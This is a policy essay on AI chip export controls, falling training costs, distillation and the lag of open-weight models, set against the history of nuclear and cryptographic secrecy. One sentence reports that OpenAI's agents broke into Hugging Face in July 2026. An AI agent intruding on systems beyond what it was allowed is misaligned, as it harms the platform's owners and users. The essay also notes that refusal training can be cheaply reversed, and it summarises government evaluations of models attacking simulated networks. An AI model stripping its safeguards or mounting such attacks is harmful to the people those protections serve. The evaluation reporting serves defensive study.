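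The think tank IFP replies that Beijing is likely to create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington does. Beijing restricted both the H20 and the H200 after Washington had allowed them, which supports this view. But the critics can argue that years of American controls taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers. Chinese developers seem less keen than Beijing to switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that they would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

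How much Chinese production weakens the controls depends on what the US government wants from them. A chip industry four years behind Nvidia cannot match American computing power, so the controls can preserve a lead even while Huawei expands. They are much less useful for keeping a particular dangerous ability out of China altogether, because inferior technology can be enough. Even basic centrifuges can enrich uranium for a bomb, whether or not other countries have better ones. Huawei's 2026 output, though small beside Nvidia's, equals about 880,000 H100s on paper, enough to fill 30 data centres like the one in the example.

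## Cheaper computation and copied models

With today's methods, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. In three years, training an equally capable model will probably take far fewer, because researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. This fall in the compute needed for a given ability, known as algorithmic progress, has no close nuclear equivalent. A skilled designer can build a bomb with somewhat less than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, but no design works with a few grams. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, therefore expects any significant quantity set for compute to remain "a moving target".

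### How fast the threshold falls

Much writing on compute controls assumes that methods improve threefold a year. After t years, the ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need:

FLOP needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years, the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 1,100 chips instead of 29,000. The site's electricity use drops from 41 megawatts to about 1.5, too little to stand out in satellite images. The November 2026 rule on rented chips would also become much less effective, because the roughly 758 H100s it allows without a license could finish the run in less than five months instead of more than ten years.

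The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it and concludes that to catch every training run that reaches a given ability, inspectors would have to monitor either a growing amount of the world's compute or a large amount from the start.

Newer estimates vary enormously. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by giving more weight to some ability levels than to others, and Epoch AI lists the median from the same data as 16. In the example, the rate makes this much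 difference:

| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 29 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | Less than one |

Researchers usually measure the rate by picking a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculating how quickly the required compute fell. Developers rarely publish their compute, so the trend may depend on a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that over a year would imply a 244 million-fold improvement (5¹²), which Epoch AI gives as a cautionary example.

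Comparing models released further apart at least gives a minimum rate of improvement. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took less than a quarter of that and scores 141 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Training compute therefore fell at least 1.8-fold a year between the two releases, and the true rate of improvement must be higher because the newer model is also much better. But these figures leave out any compute spent on larger models whose answers helped to train the smaller one.

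*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the bottom rows of the table. It compared older and newer model designs in small training experiments and found that the savings grow with the size of the run. It estimates that about a decade of progress made large runs some 3,360 times more efficient, but runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP perhaps only 20 times. Most of the gain came from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for large runs is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

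If the savings depend on size, chip controls may slow the progress that makes the controls less effective. A developer with few chips would benefit less from new methods and would have trouble discovering them, since AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its February article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Export controls on chips do little to restrict better data.

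### Training spread over many sites

A developer might also hide a large training run by dividing it among several sites. This is difficult because the chips normally exchange results after every step, and connections between distant sites are slow. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In a small experiment it cut communication about 500-fold.

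In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with computers on three continents. The rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for that run, about 1,700 times less than the example. Google had already trained its much larger Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, but it owned the fast network between them.

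Spreading a training run across several sites helps a developer hide it from satellites and electricity meters, but not from a government that counts chips when they are sold, because the run still needs at least as many chips. Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem for inspectors, because after a few years the whole run may fit into one ordinary building.

### Training, adapting and running a model

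People discussing the "cost of AI" often confuse the costs of training a model from scratch, adapting it with further training, and running it. Training from scratch is by far the most expensive, but someone who already has the weights can skip it and pay only to adapt or run the model.

Running a large model mainly takes memory. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed version needs at least 18 of them. Most hobbyists couldn't get that many, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could easily buy or rent them.

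Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models often tune them to particular tests.

The price of using a model is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) calculates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year because of competition, better hardware and better methods. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

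One copy of a model may be enough for a criminal trying to break into a hospital's computers, but a government that wants the equivalent of a million extra engineers has to run a huge number of copies at once. That still takes a great many chips, so export controls on chips can limit what the government does with a model even after the weights are public.

Adapting a model can be remarkably cheap. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model with 32 billion weights from another company, Alibaba, and trained it on answers from its own larger model, R1. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough for this:

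FLOP for one pass = 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰

One server with eight H100s could do that in less than three days. The same technique can remove a developer's precautions. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A threshold based on the compute for a full training run would not cover either use.

### Published, stolen and imitated models

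Building another warhead takes more fissile material, whereas copying a model uses nothing up and leaves the original intact.

Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of plutonium. Stealing plutonium reduces the operator's stock, so the loss may show up at the next stocktake. Copying weights removes nothing, so the company has to detect the copying itself, for example by spotting an unusually large data transfer. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, so Meta lost control of the weights even though it still had its own copy.

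Developers who publish a model's weights deliberately give up control of it and cannot withdraw it if it proves more dangerous than they thought, whereas a government that regrets selling a reactor can at least stop delivering fuel.

Companies can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. They send it large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. The answers replace some of the compute that the imitator would otherwise need. Governments learned something about one another's bombs by analysing the fallout from tests, but this is only a faint parallel, because the fallout did not provide them with plutonium.

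Copied models retain some of the original's abilities better than others. DeepSeek's adapted 32-billion-weight model scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3, but only 62.1 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 71.5. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8 per cent on the science test. Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow ability, which is more worrying if that ability is dangerous.

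Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the answers of its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what DeepSeek's experiment required. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American developers have responded by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning and strengthening their defences against mass questioning. They can also keep their best models from the public, but then they lose the income from selling access.

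### What the open-weight releases of 2026 show

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a publicly available closed model had first reached its score on an index of benchmarks 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December this lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

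Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide to its performance in practice.

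The evidence is most detailed for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, towards the upper end of the 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured in July.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 performed well below the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a small company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choosing, while the leading models did so about half the time. But in one attempt out of ten, K3 took over the whole simulated company network, which no model, open or closed, had done before April.

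Moonshot tried to make its next model, K3.1 Pro, less dangerous by removing cybersecurity data from its training, but this had only a modest effect. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the published version solves 81 per cent of the problems in one of the company's hacking tests, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restriction. On the set of browser flaws, ITHome lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7 per cent, whereas K3 scored 32 per cent when the two government institutes tested it in July. The testers may have used different set-ups, but a gain of that size in under four months suggests that general programming skill makes up for much of the missing data.

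Moonshot is a Chinese company, so Washington can make its training more expensive but cannot forbid it to publish its weights. Some companies that publish weights are not short of chips, as the release of Ergo shows. How far open-weight models trail closed ones therefore depends partly on which companies choose to publish. Meta championed open weights in 2024, turned to closed models, and has since published another open-weight model, Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* describes the release as an attempt to regain lost ground.

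### Staying ahead and reaching a level

Supporters of chip controls can reply that the best closed models keep improving too. Epoch AI calculates that their scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason step by step before answering. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that K3 was about six months behind. He adds that lags are now shorter in months than they used to be, but that more happens in each month.

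Whether this reply works depends on the danger. Some dangers come from a rival being ahead. For example, better drones or intelligence analysis help an army mainly while its opponent's are worse. More efficient training does not by itself close such a gap, because the side with more chips can use the new methods too. If both sides become three times as efficient, a tenfold advantage in compute is still tenfold. Controls can preserve such a lead as long as they keep the rival short of chips.

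Other dangers arise once someone reaches a fixed level of ability, even if others are further ahead. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus remains dangerous when a better model appears, as a crude nuclear bomb does when better bombs exist. But a crude bomb takes about as much plutonium as it did in 1945, while the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. According to Epoch AI, if progress is fast and easy to copy, novices could have enough compute to train models that help them develop biological weapons soon after the leading models can do so.

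AI Frontiers raises a complication for controls meant to preserve a lead. If open-weight models a few months old are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military tasks, governments have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and fewer important uses depend on those chips. The lead is then worth keeping only for tasks where the last few months of progress are decisive.

### What the delay is worth

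Against a fixed level of ability, chip controls can only buy time. A rough calculation shows how much. If a developer has less compute than the leaders and has to wait until better methods make up the difference, then:

Delay in years = log(compute disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Epoch AI describes many Chinese companies and developers of open models as having a tenfold disadvantage. That means a delay of 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, or one year if they improve tenfold. If distillation cuts the disadvantage to threefold, the delay at the faster rate falls to just under six months, which is close to the lags researchers have measured. The inputs are too uncertain for this match to prove much, but it suggests that chip controls achieve more when developers also prevent imitation.

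There are signs that restricting access to chips and blocking distillation together slow Chinese progress somewhat. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, postponed releases after losing access to rented chips. The article estimates that Chinese models, now three to six months behind, could fall as much as nine months behind if developers also succeed in blocking distillation.

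A few extra months help only if defenders use them. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This requires developers to give defenders early access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did this in August 2026 by initially offering GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

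The repairs also have to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to the browser's users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An organisation that takes months to install updates gains little when someone else finds and fixes a flaw.

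A short delay can do lasting good for software, because it stays repaired once its owner has updated it. But protection against a new virus may require vaccines, better ventilation and stocks of equipment, which take years. A six-month delay would help with these only if governments had already begun preparing them or could keep extending the delay.

The benefit also has to outweigh the harms, which include lost chip sales and, if governments restrict the models themselves, fewer tools for defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI considers that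 overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Polls taken in June and September 2026, before and after the release of Kimi K3's weights, found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The polls covered individuals, so they could easily have missed attacks on companies and public services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, the month of the second poll.

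## Secrecy in nuclear physics

Controls on chips hold rivals back only for a limited time, so a government might also try to keep the methods behind AI secret. People usually cite nuclear physics as the precedent. From 1939, scientists and later governments tried to keep knowledge of fission secret, at first by persuasion and then by law.

### Szilárd and the journals

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei could split. Nobody yet knew whether each split released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Three groups found the neutrons early in 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* lists them as Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York, one led by Enrico Fermi and the other by Szilárd and Walter Zinn.

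Szilárd, who had fled Germany in 1933, wanted to keep the finding from German physicists. He had already kept the idea of a chain reaction secret once, by assigning his patent on it to the British Admiralty. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot and suggested holding back results on neutrons. He also had to persuade Fermi, who doubted that a bomb was possible. Szilárd recalls in Byers, *Fermi and Szilard*, that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science but disagreed about everything else from the start.

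In March the Columbia groups sent their reports to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, but asked the editor not to print them yet. This established who had found what, and when. Szilárd then tried to win over Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose opinion carried the most weight in the field. Bohr had worked out that most of the fission occurred in the rare isotope uranium-235, and he thought that separating enough of it for a bomb would take the industrial effort of a whole country. He also believed that physics depended on openness and doubted that anyone could hide a discovery that laboratories everywhere were already repeating. The United States later made roughly the effort Bohr had predicted, spending $2 billion on the Manhattan Project.

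Joliot's group published its first result on neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. Two weeks later, Szilárd's allies cabled Paris to ask the group to stop publishing. British physicists were willing to co-operate, but Joliot refused. He called the proposal reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work. Columbia then released its own papers, and in late April the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produced. By the end of the month, German physicists had alerted two ministries in Berlin to the possible uses of fission.

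Szilárd's plan needed every capable group to join, so one refusal ended it. But silence might not have kept the Germans ignorant for long. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) explains a distinction that American officials have made since 1945 between "subjective" and "objective" secrets. A subjective secret, such as the hour of an attack, is arbitrary and soon loses its value. An objective secret, such as the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases, stays true, and anyone with the right equipment can discover it.

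Szilárd had more success in 1940, once Europe was at war. He and Fermi had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which determines whether a reactor can use graphite to slow neutrons down. Fermi wanted to publish, but the university persuaded him to wait. In June the physicist Gregory Breit began organising a committee under the National Research Council to review papers on fission for American journals. If the committee advised a delay, the journal could print the paper later with its original date, so the author lost no credit. Glenn Seaborg's group in California submitted two letters on its discovery of plutonium, but the details were not published until after the war, according to the review journal Inference (2021).

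Withholding the American graphite measurement may have had the largest effect. In 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor. He had no published American result to check this against. German physicists spent the war trying to build a reactor with heavy water, which was scarce. Galison attributes this to the American decision not to publish. Some historians say the German army knew purer graphite might work but considered it too expensive, in which case publication might have changed little.

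Katja Grace examined Szilárd's efforts in a 2015 case study, announced in MIRI's *New report*, for lessons that might help people prepare for advanced AI. According to Hatz, Grace thought the campaign had limited success but had probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research.

### Wartime secrecy and Soviet spies

After the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942, General Leslie Groves enforced strict compartmentalisation, described in Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. Workers were supposed to learn only what their own jobs required. Most Americans first heard of the project when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had known about it for years.

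*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains why Soviet spies succeeded in the Manhattan Project. Most of them acted from political conviction, and several agencies shared responsibility for catching them. The project needed talented people too badly to be selective about whom it hired. Its leaders also prioritized avoiding domestic political oversight over preventing espionage. The essay concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without spying.

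Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that an AI developer should not count on a long lead. In Hatz's summary, he argues that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. A developer that left safety research until just before it built a very powerful system would then have little time for it. The Soviet Union still had to make plutonium before it could use the stolen bomb design, but a rival that already had enough chips could use stolen AI methods much sooner.

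The silence of the American journals also alerted a Soviet physicist to the bomb project. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov looked for foreign responses to his own work on fission and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. The letter's influence is hard to judge because Soviet spies were sending similar warnings. Stalin authorised a project that year but greatly increased its resources only after Hiroshima, according to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023).

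### Data that are born secret

The US government released a good deal of information soon after the bombings. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves and his advisers had agreed to include facts that readers needed to understand the project, that scientists already knew or could work out, or that did not help anyone make a bomb. In October Truman told Congress that the essential theory was already widely known.

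Congress was considering a fairly liberal law on atomic research when a spy scandal broke in February 1946. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected with evidence of Soviet espionage. Legislators changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". They also created the category of Restricted Data, which covers all data on nuclear weapons and on making and using fissile material, unless officials have declassified them. Until 1969 a person who disclosed such data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

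Restricted Data are secret from the moment they are created, without any official's decision, and lawyers call them "born secret". Galison points out that if he thought of a new idea for a hydrogen bomb and wrote it down, the law would forbid him to possess his own page. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed clearances for this reason, although they started with no secret information. Other information becomes a government secret only when an authorised official judges that disclosure would damage national security. In 2001 only 4,132 people had that authority, and they could classify only information that the government owned or controlled, or that had been produced for it.

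In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein doubts that the law's drafters foresaw this effect on private citizens. Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced the bill, thought its fixed definition would limit the government, because the new Atomic Energy Commission could remove facts from the category but never add any. But the definition was so broad that scientists often could not tell what they were allowed to publish. In 1950 the commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine revised the article and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed.

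The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the legal category of Restricted Data but opened nuclear power to private companies, which needed information to design reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission could now declassify whole subjects at once, and it gave cleared company staff access to some data that remained secret.

### United States v. Progressive

Only one court case has tested whether the government can use the Act to stop a publication. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in weapons production. He pieced together a general account of the hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's role, saw a draft and asked a federal court to stop the magazine from printing it.

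American courts are very reluctant to forbid a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, which blocked Morland's article while the case continued. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were about past events and that no law had specifically authorised the government to suppress them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not regard it as a manual. He acknowledged that the order seriously restricted press freedom, but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

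The magazine appealed, arguing that the information was already public. Its case improved when a researcher found similar information in government reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials said they had declassified the reports by mistake. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case because the information had been published, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

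As a result, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret. The injunction held for about six months, but it bound only the magazine and its staff, so other people could still repeat Morland's research. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland had got something important right, which readers could not otherwise have known.

### Laser enrichment by a private company

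Born secret is a particular problem for companies that spend their own money on nuclear research. Government notices in 1967 and 1972 gave some of them more freedom. Research on uranium enrichment methods other than centrifuges and gaseous diffusion could stay public until it showed "reasonable potential" to produce useful amounts of fissile material. Arvin Quist, a classification specialist whom Galison quotes, called this point the technology's "adolescence".

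Laser enrichment uses a finely tuned laser to act on uranium-235 while leaving most of the uranium-238 unaffected, which could make enrichment plants smaller and cheaper to run. The Australian company Silex Systems developed one such method in the 1990s with private funding. In 2001 the US Department of Energy classified parts of it as Restricted Data, the only publicly known case in which the government has applied that classification to privately funded technology.

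The Silex case went smoothly because both governments and the company co-operated. American law could not by itself bind a company working in Sydney, so the United States first made an agreement with Australia to protect the technology. Silex hoped to sell its method in the United States, which the classification still allowed. A company that expected secrecy to destroy its business would have had far more reason to go to court, and the government might have lost.

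The adolescence rule can alert rivals to a discovery that a government wants to keep secret. They can read all the early research, and if a method then disappears from the journals, they can guess that it has started to work.

### Andreessen's story about physics

The idea of treating AI like nuclear physics became widely known through Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he described meetings he had held with Biden administration officials that May. He said he had told the officials that they could not restrict the mathematics behind AI because it was already public. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, so that "entire branches of physics basically went dark and didn't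 proceed", and that they would do the same to the mathematics of AI if they had to.

Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, recalls the exchange differently in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He says he told a White House official that restricting AI models meant outlawing mathematics. The official answered that the government could do that, because it had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s and some of the material was still classified. In this version, the official mentioned only nuclear physics and did not claim that research had stopped. Horowitz says he does not know which physics remains secret.

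Both men had reasons to dislike the administration's AI policy. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how those people remembered the conversation. No official who was present seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark about physics.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, came closest to addressing Andreessen's account in a March 2025 podcast, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Buchanan had met Andreessen once. The host played him a clip in which Andreessen claimed that officials wanted only two or three large AI companies and no start-ups. Buchanan replied that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and that the administration's record showed support for competition. The clip did not mention physics, and Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied that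 part of the account. In March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded "True" to a clip of Andreessen describing Biden's policy, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). But Sacks had not worked for Biden and offered no independent account of the meeting.

Nothing in the Biden administration's public policy suggests a plan to classify AI research. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, it published a report that found no evidence yet to justify restricting even open-weight models. An official could still have mentioned nuclear secrecy as an example of what a government can do, even if no one planned to do the same with AI.

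### Which fields were closed

The historical part of Andreessen's story is easier to check. The American government did close several fields of nuclear research, but it later reopened most of them:

| Field | Period of secrecy | Later access |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fission physics | From 1940 | Mostly public by the mid-1950s |
| Power reactors | From 1942 | Mostly public by the mid-1950s |
| Electromagnetic enrichment | During the war | Opened in stages from 1946 to 1952 |
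| Magnetic fusion | From 1951 | Public since 1958 |
| Laser fusion | From the early 1960s | Partly public in the 1970s, mostly since 1993 |
| Gas centrifuges | Again from 1960 | Key details still secret |
| Weapons physics | From 1942 | Mostly still secret |

Officials sometimes withheld basic measurements as well as engineering details. In 1950, for example, a physicist was allowed to say that neutrons produced a certain reaction in plutonium but not how likely the reaction was. Even the price of highly enriched uranium was secret until 1955. For electromagnetic enrichment, officials released the physics first and the engineering later, until the main remaining secret was which documents described the actual plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

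Magnetic fusion research uses magnetic fields to hold a gas hot enough for nuclei to fuse. It is probably the closest example of a whole branch of physics disappearing from public view, though scientists in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union continued to work on it in secret. In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described his country's research in a lecture at Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory, and two years later the three countries presented their work at a conference in Geneva. They had independently tried some similar designs and run into similar problems. Openness then helped the field. In 1969 British physicists took their own equipment to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet device called a tokamak worked as well as its builders claimed, and laboratories elsewhere soon built tokamaks too.

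Secrecy is unlikely to explain why fundamental physics has, in Horowitz's view, made so little progress since the era of Einstein and John von Neumann, although he wonders whether it does. The government never classified the whole field of particle physics or relativity, and physicists worldwide have published on both throughout. CERN's founding treaty required it to publish its results. Nobody can rule out that a secret archive holds an important discovery, but physicists in other countries could have made the same discovery and published it.

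The American secret archive is large, but little of it is nuclear physics. Galison estimated in 2004 that the secret literature was five to ten times the size of the open literature in libraries. His page counts give a smaller ratio, with roughly 8 billion secret pages against about 7.5 billion in the Library of Congress, but the larger ratio fits his other comparisons, such as four million people with security clearances against 500,000 college professors. The Department of Energy had about 280 million classified pages in 1995, which would have taken its staff 9,000 years to review. That was 3.5 per cent of the 8 billion, and many of those pages would have covered engineering or administration.

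Officials could not use nuclear secrecy law to classify AI mathematics, because its Restricted Data category covers only nuclear subjects. Ordinary classification could cover the government's own AI work, such as the tests of AI hacking ability that a June 2026 order made secret, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The government would probably need a new law to classify methods that companies developed with their own money, and the courts have never settled whether the Constitution permits a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

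### What secrecy gained and cost

The hydrogen bomb gives a rough idea of how long secrecy can delay other countries. The United States tested its first in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. Secrecy therefore delayed these countries by at most 3 to 16 years. The delay from secrecy must have been shorter for China and France, which first had to develop ordinary atomic bombs and produce enough material. Horowitz overstates the case when he says that classification did nothing useful. His evidence is that Soviet spies stole the design of the first atomic bomb, but they did so before the Restricted Data law existed, and their success does not show that secrecy failed to slow countries with fewer spies.

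Secrecy also kept information from people who were supposed to oversee the nuclear programme. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission considered its hydrogen bomb research too secret to discuss with its own Military Liaison Committee. In 1947 a commission official instructed staff to withhold documents about human experiments if releasing them might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent.

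Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released many records of such experiments after 1993, as part of a wider effort to reduce nuclear secrecy. Some of the pressure came from laser fusion scientists, who wanted to discuss their research openly. Her disclosures were permanent, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) observes that her successors behaved more like her predecessors.

According to Hatz's review, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can also damage an organisation's internal debate and the trust that rivals need to co-operate. The wartime project illustrates the first problem. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but as *Are you really in a race?* points out, Germany had decided against a comparable programme in 1942. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this only in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when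 he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

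## Secrecy and access controls in AI

AI developers depend on secrecy more than the developers of nuclear weapons did, because a rival with enough chips can use a stolen method or model almost at once. How well AI knowledge can be contained depends on its form. Nobody can take back a training method once it is published. A company can guard its model weights, which are stored as a file, until somebody copies them. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off access within hours.

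Encryption is the closest precedent for restricting the ideas behind AI. Like AI research, it consists largely of mathematics and code, and anyone who knows a method can use it without rare materials.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had little competition from universities in cryptography research. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. Online banking and shopping now depend on it.

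An NSA employee warned a professional association of engineers that a conference talk by Hellman's group might violate export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The warning was unofficial, and Hellman gave the talk himself in place of two students, whom a long court case could have hurt more.

In the summer of 1980, NSA director Bobby Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key method. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) records that the NSA expected open publication of the results to do serious harm and suggested that both men approach it for support. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because the agency could have classified the work it funded.

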